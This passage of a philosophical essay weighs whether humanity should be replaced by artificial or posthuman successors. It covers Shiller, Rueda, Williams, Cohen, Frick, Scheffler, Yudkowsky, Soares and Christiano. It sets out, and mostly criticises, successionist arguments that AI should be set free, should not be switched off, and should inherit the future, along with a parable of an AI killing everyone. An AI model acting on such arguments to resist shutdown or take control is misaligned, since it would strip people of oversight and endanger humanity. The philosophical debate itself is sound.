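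Shiller considers the objection that human flaws make life deeper, which resembles Kass's defence of mortality. He grants that some obstacles make lives better, but doubts that humans happen to have the right ones. We don't teach our children to be careless with money so that they will later appreciate being solvent. Designers could also give artificial creatures whatever limits turned out to be good for them. They could build creatures that die, gamble too much, or look for love and usually fail because of their own insecurities.

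The reply works against anyone who thinks that human limits are uniquely good. But a woman whose maker made her nervous on dates to add depth to her life can be angry with her maker, whereas she could blame chance if her nerves came from an unlucky childhood. Being told that it was for her own good might not satisfy her.

Another objection is that humans could improve themselves instead. Medicine may eventually cure most diseases and slow ageing, and genetic changes might reduce the human tendency to cruelty. Shiller answers that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. Genes affect us through complicated interactions with our surroundings, so removing one problem may cause a worse one elsewhere. In 2017 he thought that artificial intelligence was progressing much faster than cures for our emotional troubles, and he was plainly right.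 But his argument depends on progress towards happy artificial minds, and the ability to prove hard theorems may not bring a machine any closer to happiness.

He adds that even perfected humans would need farmland, houses and a good deal of space. This counts only against having large biological bodies. If Moravec's brain surgery worked, people could move into computers and free up the farmland, and those who still regard them as human would have no reason to want humanity replaced.

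The last objection Shiller discusses is that humans, like gorillas and blue whales, add to the world's diversity. He accepts that a planet full of identical happy creatures would lack something. But he thinks artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and he doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives just for variety. He also points out that humans have destroyed much natural diversity, and suggests that a world of artificial beings could return much of the Earth to its natural state. That suggestion fits badly with a footnote in which he says it is about equally plausible that, because wild animals suffer so much, we should also eradicate all animal life and give its resources to artificial creatures.

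Finally, Shiller allows that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities. He treats this concession as minor, but it changes the argument. Eight million people would use about a thousandth of the resources that eight billion do. If there is any value in having humans around, keeping those eight million would preserve it with few resources. So Shiller's premises support a very large reduction in the human population, but hardly bear on whether the last few million should disappear. Those who remained might live in something like Bernal's human zoo, though Shiller would presumably want them to know it.

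Shiller accepts that some readers will take his argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, and suggests three ways they might do so. They could deny that people can create artificial minds, or that anyone could ever know they had. He finds this very reasonable, especially the second part, but warns that a better understanding of minds might one day rule out this objection. They could deny that we owe future generations much, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. Or they could say that something about humans is irreplaceable. The only candidate he names is naturalness, which he thinks people would choose just to avoid his conclusion. He attributes most of the remaining resistance to bias in favour of our own species. Those who defend loyalty to humanity disagree with him mainly over whether it is only a bias.

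### The costs of getting there

Rueda examines a similar proposal about genetic enhancement. He imagines that radical changes to human genes add up until enhanced and unenhanced people can no longer have children together and become two species. He formulates the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement towards creating posthuman lives substantially more valuable than our own. He thinks a strict classical utilitarian who accepts this principle should also accept human extinction, since five billion posthumans with twice our welfare would be better than eight billion of us.

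Rueda isn't such a utilitarian, and he rejects the principle, partly because the change would involve whole societies and large parts of humanity would refuse to take part. Unequal access to enhancement could create new hierarchies, and two species living side by side might fight or try to dominate each other. A defender could settle for a mixed world, but Rueda answers that the principle requires replacing humans entirely. Shiller would probably mind a mixed world less, given his token human communities, but the danger of conflict would be the same.

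Rueda also thinks the principle is unjust to the generations in between. They would make sacrifices for posthumanity without enjoying it, while spending less on poverty or climate change, and laboratory animals would suffer in the research. An asteroid or a nuclear war might then end the transition halfway. The objection that people would make sacrifices for benefits they won't live to see isn't decisive, because the same is true of planting an oak wood or cutting carbon emissions. The risk of stopping halfway is more serious. A half-planted oak wood still has some value, but if humanity had shrunk to a few old people before its successors could look after themselves, neither would have a future. Shiller's plan would therefore be safer if the successors were thriving before the human population began to shrink.

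Rueda's remaining worry is that we don't know what posthumans would value. A chimpanzee can't imagine most of what humans care about, and we may be just as badly placed to plan a utopia for minds far beyond ours. We can improve the lives of animals unlike us, but only because we can observe them and find out what they like, and we can't observe beings who don't exist. This is a good objection to designing posthuman lives in detail, but it is weaker against Shiller, who assumes we could design the successors' desires along with their circumstances. However, a designer with that much control could also create beings who were delighted with very little.

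Posthumans might also decide that their own lives weren't good enough and arrange their extinction to make way for something better. Rueda takes this possibility from the philosopher Markus Schrenk and sees in it a risk of endless dissatisfaction. On Shiller's view, too, the successors should step aside as soon as a much better replacement is possible. He could answer that the process would stop once lives were as good as they could be, though every civilisation before then would have to give way to the next.

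Rueda concludes that pursuing posthumanity through our own extinction isn't a duty and is a mistake even as an optional sacrifice. He doesn't solve the problem that moderate enhancements, each wanted for ordinary reasons such as avoiding disease, might also add up to a new species over a very long time. Humanity could then end without anybody having chosen it.

### Whether the universe is going somewhere

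Many people who welcome humanity's replacement are less interested in the successors' well-being than Shiller is. David Price wrote about some of them in a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he was used to AI researchers who thought it would be easy to make AI serve human interests and others who feared it would kill everyone. Then he met people who asked why human extinction would be such a big deal, whom he calls the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". In passages excerpted by Slashdot, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier tells him that such talk is a staple of AI researchers' dinners and parties, where some think that having children makes people too attached to the human species. Lanier believes that few people hold this view but that they have a lot of influence, though nobody seems to have counted them.

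In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel, who wants a new humanism to oppose them, describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". The phrase comes from Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm. He uses it for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one of the torches that carry it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed, telling the other guests that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

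Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, divides the history of the universe into stages. Dust became stars, stars gave rise to planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now producing designed minds. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the effective accelerationism movement, appeals to thermodynamics instead. In *Notes on e/acc Principles and Tenets* (2022), he and a pseudonymous co-author claim that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that are better at capturing and using energy, and that intelligent civilisations are especially good at this. They want to follow the "will of the universe" and say they have no particular allegiance to biological life.

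These three don't say quite the same thing, but much of what they say fits a common argument:

1. Over billions of years, the universe has produced more and more complex and capable things.
2. Artificial minds are the next stage, and will go further than humans can.
3. Whatever carries this process forward is better than whatever holds it back.
4. So people should welcome artificial successors, and shouldn't restrain them for humanity's sake.

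The first two premises are about what happens, and they can be disputed, since most living things are still single-celled and many parasites have become simpler. But even if both are true, they imply nothing about what anyone should do without the third premise, which physics and biology cannot establish. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The biologist T. H. Huxley made the same point about evolution in an 1893 lecture, observing that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do.

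Verdon's version of the argument shows the problem with judging outcomes by energy use. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest does, but that is no reason to start one. Verdon could reply that intelligent beings will use far more energy in the long run, but then Alexander's unconscious paperclip maximiser would be a great success if it took galaxies apart. Anyone who thinks that would be a waste must value something other than energy use.

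Sutton also argued, in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that succession is inevitable because humanity has no united view of how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. If he is right, there is no point in telling people to allow succession. But if people could prevent it, the universe's direction depends partly on their choices, so they can't use that direction to decide what to do. Shiller raised the same problem about comparing our choices with the course history was already taking.

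When Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species die out eventually. But eventual extinction doesn't justify wiping out a species, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't excuse murder. Sutton also compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Few parents would, but most would try very hard to stop a grown-up son from killing the neighbours. The comparison also assumes that AIs matter morally as children do, which is disputed.

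Sutton then made a more defensible claim, that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK. This is a claim about value, as is Faggella's condition that the successor be morally valuable. The history of stars and planets doesn't support either claim, because a better universe would be better even if evolution had been heading somewhere else. Sutton and Faggella would still have to say what makes it better. A reader who commented on the post *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* warns against using formulas for this. If someone's mathematics implies that a uniform cloud of gas or a giant table of random numbers has the greatest possible value, the mathematics is probably wrong. The same reader thinks a successionist needn't maximise anything, and might just come to find AI descendants more compassionate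 and intelligent than biological ones. Matthew Barnett, whose position comes up later, relies on a different claim, that AIs with their own goals might do about as much good as humans.

If the universe is better when whoever lives in it is better off, Sutton and Faggella end up with Shiller's argument and its difficulties. They would also have to give up Larry Page's advice, as Price reports it, to set digital minds free and "let the best minds win". Price interprets such remarks as the old idea that might makes right. Page may have meant the morally best minds, but nobody has shown that those would win. Shiller's complaint about human beings is that competition shaped them to survive rather than to be happy. If artificial minds fought over the Earth's resources, the winners would have the traits that win fights, and might well be as anxious and aggressive as we are. Someone who wants better-off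 successors should therefore want humans to keep control of them until we know whether they are better off.

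## The case that humanity's survival matters for its own sake

Many people who object to being replaced don't doubt that their successors could live well, but they want human beings to go on. Shiller treated this wish mainly as bias. The EA Forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that longtermists who want to slow AI down rely on the same preference for the human species without stating it, rather than on concern for everyone who can feel. Some philosophers hold this preference openly and see nothing wrong with it. The best known is Bernard Williams, whose essay *The Human Prejudice* was published posthumously in 2006.

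### Important to whom

Williams thinks that whatever is important is important *to* someone. He argues that a universe without God has no cosmic point of view, such as Sidgwick's "point of view of the Universe", from which human beings could be important or unimportant. He grants that if God took a special interest in human beings, as people once believed, nothing could be more absolute than the importance this gave them, but he doesn't believe God does. On his view, human beings unsurprisingly matter more to us, and we can rescue them first from a burning building without claiming that they rank higher.

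Critics often ask what feature of humans justifies this preference. If the answer is language or culture, Williams wonders why these are better than the astonishing things insects do, and suspects that we rate them highly because they are ours. He asks the same question of Singer, who gives special weight to the lives of beings with properties such as rationality and self-awareness, an approach Williams calls personism. If those properties matter because we care about them, being human matters for the same reason. If the world is simply better for containing them, the personist seems to imagine that our talents are "being cheered on by the universe".

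This argument puts the two sides on a more equal footing, but it doesn't show that Singer is wrong. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone who thinks humans are not more important than other animals is also judging from a human point of view. A farmer can believe that her pigs' pain is as bad as her own without believing in a cosmic point of view. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but concedes that his only real argument against someone who values sentience and not humanity is that this person's values have no firmer foundation than his own.

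Savulescu thinks they do have a firmer foundation. In an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", he argues that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whatever we care about. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from their existing motives could motivate them to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that Williams thought deliberation and imagination could do much to change what people care about. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu. Grau adds that if some reasons are independent of our motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. Even if Savulescu is right about reasons in general, he would still have to show that this one isn't genuine.

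Many utilitarians explain impartial value by imagining an observer who knows about every creature and cares about all of them equally. Williams thought that an observer who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both replied that the observer would share everyone's happiness too, and Singer said that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose annihilation. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death.

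Singer seems to be right, because a hospital manager can allocate kidneys fairly without feeling every patient's pain, and might do it worse if she felt it. The observer also couldn't help us choose between an unadvancing humanity and its replacement, since on Williams's account it would want to destroy both.

### Benevolent aliens

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than we are. They conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us, and they can remove either painlessly. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) asks the same question about malevolent aliens, but that case is easy because almost everyone agrees that people may defend themselves against an unjust attack. Resisting Williams's aliens is harder to justify because, by impartial standards,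 they may be right.

Williams suspects that personists would collaborate. If they wanted to resist, he doesn't see how they could be sure that their wish wasn't what they themselves would call a self-serving prejudice. A humanist can resist out of loyalty to the species, which Williams compares to a people's loyalty to its own culture when another group wants to dominate or absorb it. He recognizes that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence, but thinks they can also give people's lives a rich and particular character.

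Savulescu thinks people could have reason to resist being killed even without any loyalty to their species. Even if morality required someone to die for a better world, self-interest and autonomy would still give them reasons to live, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. This is a good answer when humans are replaced by violence, but it doesn't cover a couple who choose to have artificial children instead of human ones, because nobody's life is at stake and they are doing what they want. Loyalty to humanity would give this couple a reason to reconsider.

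Williams doesn't say how strong the reason is. Most loyalties can be outweighed. A woman may save her brother from drowning rather than two strangers, but few people would let her sacrifice a city for him. This suggests loyalty to humanity would be outweighed too if the successors' lives would be good enough. But the people in the city would die and could complain of her choice, whereas successors who never exist could not, so a fairly modest loyalty might be enough to justify not creating them. If the successors already existed and would starve unless humans gave up most of the Earth's farmland, the case would be much more like that of the city.

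Whether this loyalty extends to a humanity that changes itself depends on who counts as one of us. Williams evidently wanted to protect more than bare survival, since he objected to aliens removing our peculiarities. But having someone else remake you is different from choosing to change. In his summary of a talk on the subject, reproduced in *Bernard Williams* (2013), he says we should argue from what we care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'". People who had gone through Moravec's gradual brain surgery might well belong, especially if their friends and relatives still recognised them.

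Savulescu thinks species can't matter because it depends only on genes or on who can interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects that nobody would mind very much. Grau agrees, but he argues that the ordinary idea of a human being is much older than genetics and that we would go on applying it to our silicon neighbours. This is a good defence of Williams, but it weakens humanism as an argument against replacement. If our silicon neighbours are human, and the carbon half has fewer and fewer children until it dies out, it isn't clear that a humanist has lost anything.

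### Whether loyalty to humanity is like racism

Savulescu holds that "it's a human being" is no better a reason for favouring someone than "he's white". Williams had pointed out that the two attitudes usually work differently. Racists either discriminate without saying much about it or justify themselves with rationalisations, such as the claim that their victims are less intelligent. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they speak of human rights, and usually feel no need to give another reason.

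Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also openly favour white people without giving a further reason. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove humanism innocent. That is fair, but it means that defenders of humanism can't use the difference to rebut the charge. A landlord who says he prefers white tenants is still a racist even if he has never thought of a reason.

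Williams also noticed that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and demand equality, whereas other animals never will. In his view, the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This difference would not apply to artificial minds, which could presumably argue their own case, perhaps better than we could argue ours.

Relationships probably explain why we care about particular people better than they explain why we care about the species. They might justify loyalty to humanity but not to a race, because nearly everyone we love or depend on is human, while friendships, marriages and workplaces often cross racial lines. But most humans are strangers to us, and a lonely man may have a closer relationship with a machine he talks to every evening than with anyone in the next town.

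Wanting humanity to survive seems more like loyalty than prejudice. About 70,000 people speak Faroese, and hardly anyone would call them racist for hoping that their great-grandchildren will speak it too. They want something of their own to continue, whereas a Faroese doctor who refused to treat foreigners would be treating other people's interests as less important. Alexander makes a related comparison in Astral Codex Ten between humans facing an alien fleet and Native Americans facing European colonists. In both cases, people can defend their lives and their way of life without thinking that the newcomers are inferior.

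Williams can therefore distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism in this case, but he needs a principle about what any group may do for its own sake. That principle would let humans decline to create their successors or refuse to die out for them, but not enslave artificial minds or ignore their pain. If the successors already existed, they could appeal to it too.

### Keeping what already exists

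A person can want to keep humanity without being loyal to it, in the way that one might want to keep an old cathedral in someone else's country. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen described this attitude as a kind of conservatism. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could take their place. He separates two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it:

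- *Particular value.* We value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. If a city could melt down a fine medieval bell and use the bronze to cast a slightly finer one, this would be a reason to leave the old bell alone.
- *Personal value.* We value a thing because of its special relation to us. A widower may prefer his wife's scratched ring to a perfect one.

Cohen also discusses, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit ourselves, which is close to what Sandel says about children's talents. All three ideas apply to humanity because it is a particular thing, it is ours, and nobody designed it.

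Conservatives of this kind don't deny that the replacement might be better. Cohen, quoted in *Question of Conservatism* (2008), says that they "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". The post replies that we all favour the people we love over others we might have got on with even better, but that this only shows how attachment distorts our preferences, sometimes fortunately. Cohen turns this bias into a principle that applies even to things we have no personal connection with.

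The objection is less convincing when the valuable things are people. If a school could exchange its pupils for happier ones who would exist only if the exchange happened, the headteacher shouldn't need to be fond of her present pupils to refuse. But part of her reason would be that the exchange would wrong them. A gradual decline in population wouldn't wrong anyone in this way, so the case for keeping humanity would have to rest on the value of humanity itself, which makes it more like the bell example than the school example.

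Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more modest explanation. We become attached to things that make up part of our lives, even things with little value of their own, and losing them is painful. This gives us a reason to favour something a person is attached to over something nobody is attached to yet. The reason therefore depends on the people who have the attachment. If, over several generations, humans came to feel more at home with their artificial companions than with one another, Quigley's reason for keeping humanity would weaken, though humanity might be as valuable as ever.

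In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that favouring what exists is not always irrational. He begins with the Coca-Cola Company, which replaced its original drink with a sweeter one in 1985. Many customers wanted the old one back, though tasters who didn't know which was which had tended to prefer the new one. Economists usually call such behaviour status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are merely because they are that way, and assume that it is a mistake.

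Nebel considers two kinds of theory about what makes a preference rational. On subjective theories, it depends on what the person already cares about, and Nebel thinks someone who cares about keeping things as they are can't plausibly be called irrational on such theories for preferring to do so. On objective theories, some things are worth preferring whether or not anyone prefers them. Nebel discusses an objective theory on which it is rational to favour existing things of value, as Cohen does. If that theory is true, a person can consistently prefer to keep humans in our world and to keep the successors in a world where they came first, because a different valuable thing already exists in each world.

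Nebel's defence allows that a wish to keep humanity can be ordinary bias. Cohen's principle covers only things that have value, so someone who wants to keep both humanity and dementia, just because dementia has always existed, is probably uncomfortable with change. The principle gives people who have humanity now a reason to keep it, but it doesn't rank the two futures for everyone. Flourishing successors in the year 9000 would have an equally good reason to keep themselves, and no reason to undo the replacement.

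Cohen declined to say how much weight this reason carries. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to compare it with other truths that may conflict with it. But Cohen did write that we should not replace valuable things "even (within limits)" with better ones, and a review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as "non-absolute". Suppose a conservative counts existing value three times over. She would turn down successors whose lives were worth twice as much in total as humanity's, but not four times as much. Even counting existing value three thousand times over would not offset Bostrom's estimate that settling the universe would allow 10¹⁶ times as many lives. At that scale, she could still favor keeping humanity only if extra lives don't simply add to the value of the alternative.

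The conservative view also allows a good deal of gradual change. An old college that admits women for the first time is still the same college, but it wouldn't be if the trustees demolished it and founded a better one on the site. Likewise, humanity would still be humanity if it cured dementia or doubled human lifespans. But after ten thousand years of such changes, a conservative might find that nothing she wanted to keep was left, and be unable to say when it was lost.

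### Sustaining humanity without maximising it

Longtermists usually want humanity to survive so that there will be many more happy lives. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts this reason with another, that humanity has final value, meaning roughly that it is valuable in itself. Frick thinks the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity, much as one would try to sustain a language or protect a great work of art. Someone who loves Faroese, for example, wants enough speakers to keep the language alive but doesn't have to want as many as possible.

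A few million people would be enough to keep humanity going, so Frick's reason supports keeping the small human communities that Shiller was willing to allow. It doesn't require humans to fill the other eight billion places, which they might gradually leave to successors. It probably rules out a zoo like Bernal's, because a humanity that other beings keep as an exhibit seems to fall short of what its admirers hoped for, as does a language that survives only in recordings.

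How strong Frick's reason to sustain humanity needs to be depends on the value of creating happy successors. Frick discusses the "intuition of neutrality", that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. If this is right, the successors' happiness gives us no reason to create them, and even a small reason to sustain humanity would be enough to favour keeping it. If it is wrong, we have to weigh Frick's reason against a possibly enormous number of happy lives. The successors' civilisation might also be valuable in itself once it existed, but that would not necessarily give us a reason to create it.

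Frick leaves open what would count as humanity's survival. *‘Humanity’* argues that most people, if pressed, wouldn't say that humanity is just all the humans alive now. They seem to think of it as something like a corporation, which can replace its whole staff, even with machines, and still be the same corporation. A humanist and a successionist might disagree about whether humanity could do the same.

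Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, is sceptical that humanity's survival matters for its own sake. Humanity will disappear sooner or later, and he argues that it doesn't matter exactly when. Someone who thinks it is good that there is jazz needn't think the world gets better with every extra century of it. Lenman recognises that people ordinarily want successors, as when they have children partly to leave behind something they value. But he thinks this concern can be outweighed, especially if those who come later would suffer badly.

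If Lenman is right, a billion-year plateau is no better than a thousand-year one merely because it is longer. But his argument doesn't help the successionist much. If extra centuries of human life add no value, it is hard to see why extra centuries of successors' lives would, unless the successors brought a new kind of good into the world, as the first jazz musicians did.

The date of extinction could still matter a great deal to the people alive near the end. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but that these will eventually favour hastening the end. This could happen if the last habitable places became so harsh that most lives there were miserable. Our descendants might then owe it to one another to carry on even though impartial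 reasons favoured stopping. Handfield says this conflict could be tragic.

### Needing people to come after us

Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on later generations more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks the reader to imagine learning that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, although their own lives would be no shorter. He expects many to lose interest in what they were doing. A researcher might see little point in a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and Scheffler thinks even novels and friendships might seem less worthwhile.

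In that story the reader's friends and children die too, which may be what upsets people. So Scheffler considers the scenario of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. He thinks people would still despair, even though nobody would die early. He concludes, in a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that our own survival matters less to us than humanity's in one specific sense, because humanity's imminent disappearance would do more to stop us valuing other things than our own deaths would.

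Nobody has lived through the infertility case, so these are guesses about how people would react. Some people also find meaning in things that don't need a future, such as a good dinner or a sick friend's company. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects in Boston Review that there must eventually be a last generation. If each generation's lives had value only because of the next one's, the last generation's lives would have none, and neither would anyone else's. This would be like a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors only as long as new ones keep joining. Scheffler's claim is about our confidence that what we do matters, so he can reply that the last people's lives would be worse but not worthless. His view still gives each generation a strong reason to hope for another.

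It is less clear that the next generation has to be human. The cancer researcher's work would lose its point if robots replaced us, because robots cannot get cancer. But a historian might be content with robots who read her books and argued about them, and someone trying to prove a theorem may not care who uses the proof. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us reason to want successors who could carry on our projects, whether they are greatly changed humans or artificial minds that grew up with our culture. It gives us very little reason to want successors who would forget us within a year, however happy they were.

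### Humanism in 2026

Sigal Samuel interviewed Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, for her Vox article calling for a new humanism. Vallor is a committed humanist who does not oppose technology. In a passage reprinted in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she borrows the word "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. As far as we know, she says, no other creature has to get up in the morning and decide whether to live differently from the day before or keep its promises. People have no blueprint for what a human is supposed to be, so they are responsible for choosing.

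This kind of humanism suits a humanity that changes itself better than Cohen's conservatism does, because on this view changing is part of what is valuable. It can be compatible with the plateau, since people can decide to live differently without a new machine, but it gives a strong reason to object to rulers who forbid them to. It gives less reason to object to successors. If an artificial mind could wonder how to live and hold itself to its promises, it would have what Vallor suggests may be unique about humans. She would need some further reason, such as loyalty or Cohen's conservatism, to prefer that humans be the ones who have it.

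Pope Leo XIV makes a much stronger claim in *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, which the Vatican published in May 2026. In a passage quoted in LaPresse's *Risk of new forms of dehumanisation* (2026), he says that God has given us a magnificent humanity "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour". Williams was careful not to claim any such rank for human beings. The Pope's premise may give believers a reason to keep humanity that no number of happy machines could outweigh. It gives no reason to people who don't believe in God, though they may agree with much else in the encyclical.

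According to the Vatican's Dicastery for the Laity, Family and Life, the encyclical also criticises transhumanism and posthumanism for treating progress as the overcoming of human limits, and describes fragility and finitude as conditions in which relationships, care and openness to God can flourish. This resembles Kass's defence of mortality. A humanity that had plateaued with good hospitals and fair wages would fit the encyclical's view better than one that set out to live for a thousand years.

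In *Why I Am Not a Successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to random people with similar traits. She thinks biology has hardwired this preference into her. She doesn't claim that humanity is splendid, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. The origin of the preference doesn't show that it is a good one, since biology may also have given people a tendency to distrust strangers. But she doesn't present it as a fact about what is valuable, so a successionist can't refute her by showing that artificial minds would be happier.

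Only she can tell how strong her preference is, and nobody else has to share it. Her comparison with a family suggests that the preference could still hold if people changed a great deal. A granddaughter who edited her genes, or even moved her mind into a computer, would still be family. An artificial mind that had learned from everything the family ever wrote would share no ancestors with them, though parents who have adopted a child may not think that ancestry determines who is family.

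## The case that it matters what the successors care about

Shiller focuses on whether the successors would be better off than we are, and Panickssery focuses on whether they would be her own kind. Other writers care more about what the successors would love and do with their time. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he says he would be delighted by a galaxy of beings who look nothing like humans and enjoy things he could never understand. But he expects such a galaxy only if the minds that shape the future inherit, in some detail, what humans care about. Otherwise, he thinks the future will contain almost nothing worth having.

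### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has nearly all human values but isn't bored by repetition. It works out which experience is best and repeats it until the end of time. Suppose the experience is finishing a violin concerto and hearing the hall fall silent before the applause. If the moment lasts a minute, the mind will have had it about five hundred trillion times after a billion years.

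This mind is sentient and content. If pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well, its life goes about as well as a life can. Yudkowsky thinks a future like this would be so dull and pointless that nobody should mourn its loss.

He also imagines a mind that enjoys the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but has made no discovery and has no lover or friend. Another mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. (He isn't sure that this is possible.) He concludes that human values have several parts, and that losing one can sometimes ruin everything. This would make sense if some goods multiply instead of adding up. If pleasure, variety and contact with reality each score ten, reducing variety to zero removes a third of the total when we add the scores, but all of it when we multiply them.

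Someone who thinks only pleasure matters can reply that the violinist's loop seems awful because we imagine being stuck in it ourselves. We would soon be sick of the concerto, but this mind never is. The reply has some force, and the loop does seem better than bare rock. It is much harder to believe that the loop is as good as a civilisation whose people get the same amount of pleasure from many different things.

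Yudkowsky thinks evolution happened to give humans a desire for novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would lack it. In his view, people who expect any intelligent mind to get bored eventually confuse this desire with another reason for trying new things, which is to find something better. A woman who moves to a new town for a year should try plenty of restaurants at first, because one of them may be better than her current favourite. Once she is confident that she has found the best, this reason disappears, and if she still wants to eat somewhere else, she must want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks no argument would convince a mind without this desire that it was making a mistake, because by its own standards it wouldn't be.

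An early critic answered that parrots and dogs, which have to learn a lot in changing surroundings, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The critic concluded that if minds have to keep competing in a changing world, the successful ones will be curious, so we should protect competition instead of trying to write human values into a machine. This is a reason to expect curiosity while the competition lasts. But a single AI that had beaten all its rivals would no longer need curiosity, and competition might also preserve traits that make its winners miserable.

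### Respecting a mind and giving it the future

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *sentience matters* (Soares, 2023) that a mind with strange values still counts. By "sentience" he means that there is somebody home, which is closer to consciousness as defined earlier. He holds that all such lives matter, whether they run on brains or computers, and that we should treat such AIs as people and never own them. But his strong guess is that AIs won't care about other conscious minds by default. He therefore wants researchers to build minds that care about valuable things from the start, instead of building minds that want something else and forcing them to behave.

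It isn't clear that anyone knows how to shape an AI's values without wronging the AI. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the post that developers train a series of systems, each a little closer to what they want, rather than writing an AI's values from scratch. If those systems are conscious, this may resemble changing a person's brain whenever they displease you. Soares agreed that he would be uneasy about anything like breeding a race of slaves, and would have fewer qualms if training were more like a child growing up. Another commenter gave the example of the house-elf, a fictional servant who finds fulfilment in serving. Nobody has to force a house-elf to work, so if it is wrong to make one, it must be because of what its maker chose for it to want.

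As a third commenter noted, respecting minds that already exist doesn't commit anyone to making more of them. It also doesn't mean that a conscious AI that cares most about paperclips should get a galaxy.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that they favour humans. They say they do care about other minds, including minds with values nothing like ours, and would like humanity to build minds greater than itself one day. They would also hate to see twenty-first-century values fixed in place forever. They object to building a superintelligence soon because they expect it to kill everyone and then make a future that even people with very broad sympathies would find horrible.

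Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to the paradox of tolerance, the worry that a society which tolerates everyone may fall to people who tolerate nobody. Someone who wants a universe with many kinds of minds can't give all of it to a mind that wants only one kind of thing. Both writers can imagine a mature civilisation that includes a few minds with no interest in variety or feeling, as long as those minds can't kill their neighbours.

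In a parable on the same page, Soares describes AI engineers who reassure themselves that their machine won't be obsessed with one simple thing. One of them remarks that humans would seem obsessed to a being that wanted only titanium cubes, since we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare a galaxy for cubes. Another takes comfort in thinking that the machine's goals will at least be complex. The machine then burns every human and alien it can reach for fuel and fills the universe with puppet shows. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever talk alike, but they have no audience, and neither the puppets nor the machine can feel anything.

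The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity or intelligence is enough. It is less useful against someone who cares about welfare, because that person would also be appalled by galaxies of unfeeling puppets. To persuade them, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that even a conscious superintelligence probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

### What makes a good successor

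In "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, distinguished whether an AI is a moral patient, for example because it can suffer, from whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. A man who wants to burn down every library is a moral patient, and his pain matters as much as anyone's, but it would be a disaster if he succeeded. An unfeeling machine that wanted only to keep a happy city running would have no welfare of its own, yet we could be glad when it succeeded. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if we would be happy for it to take over the future, and he thought at the time that working out which AIs qualify might be the most important question in moral philosophy.

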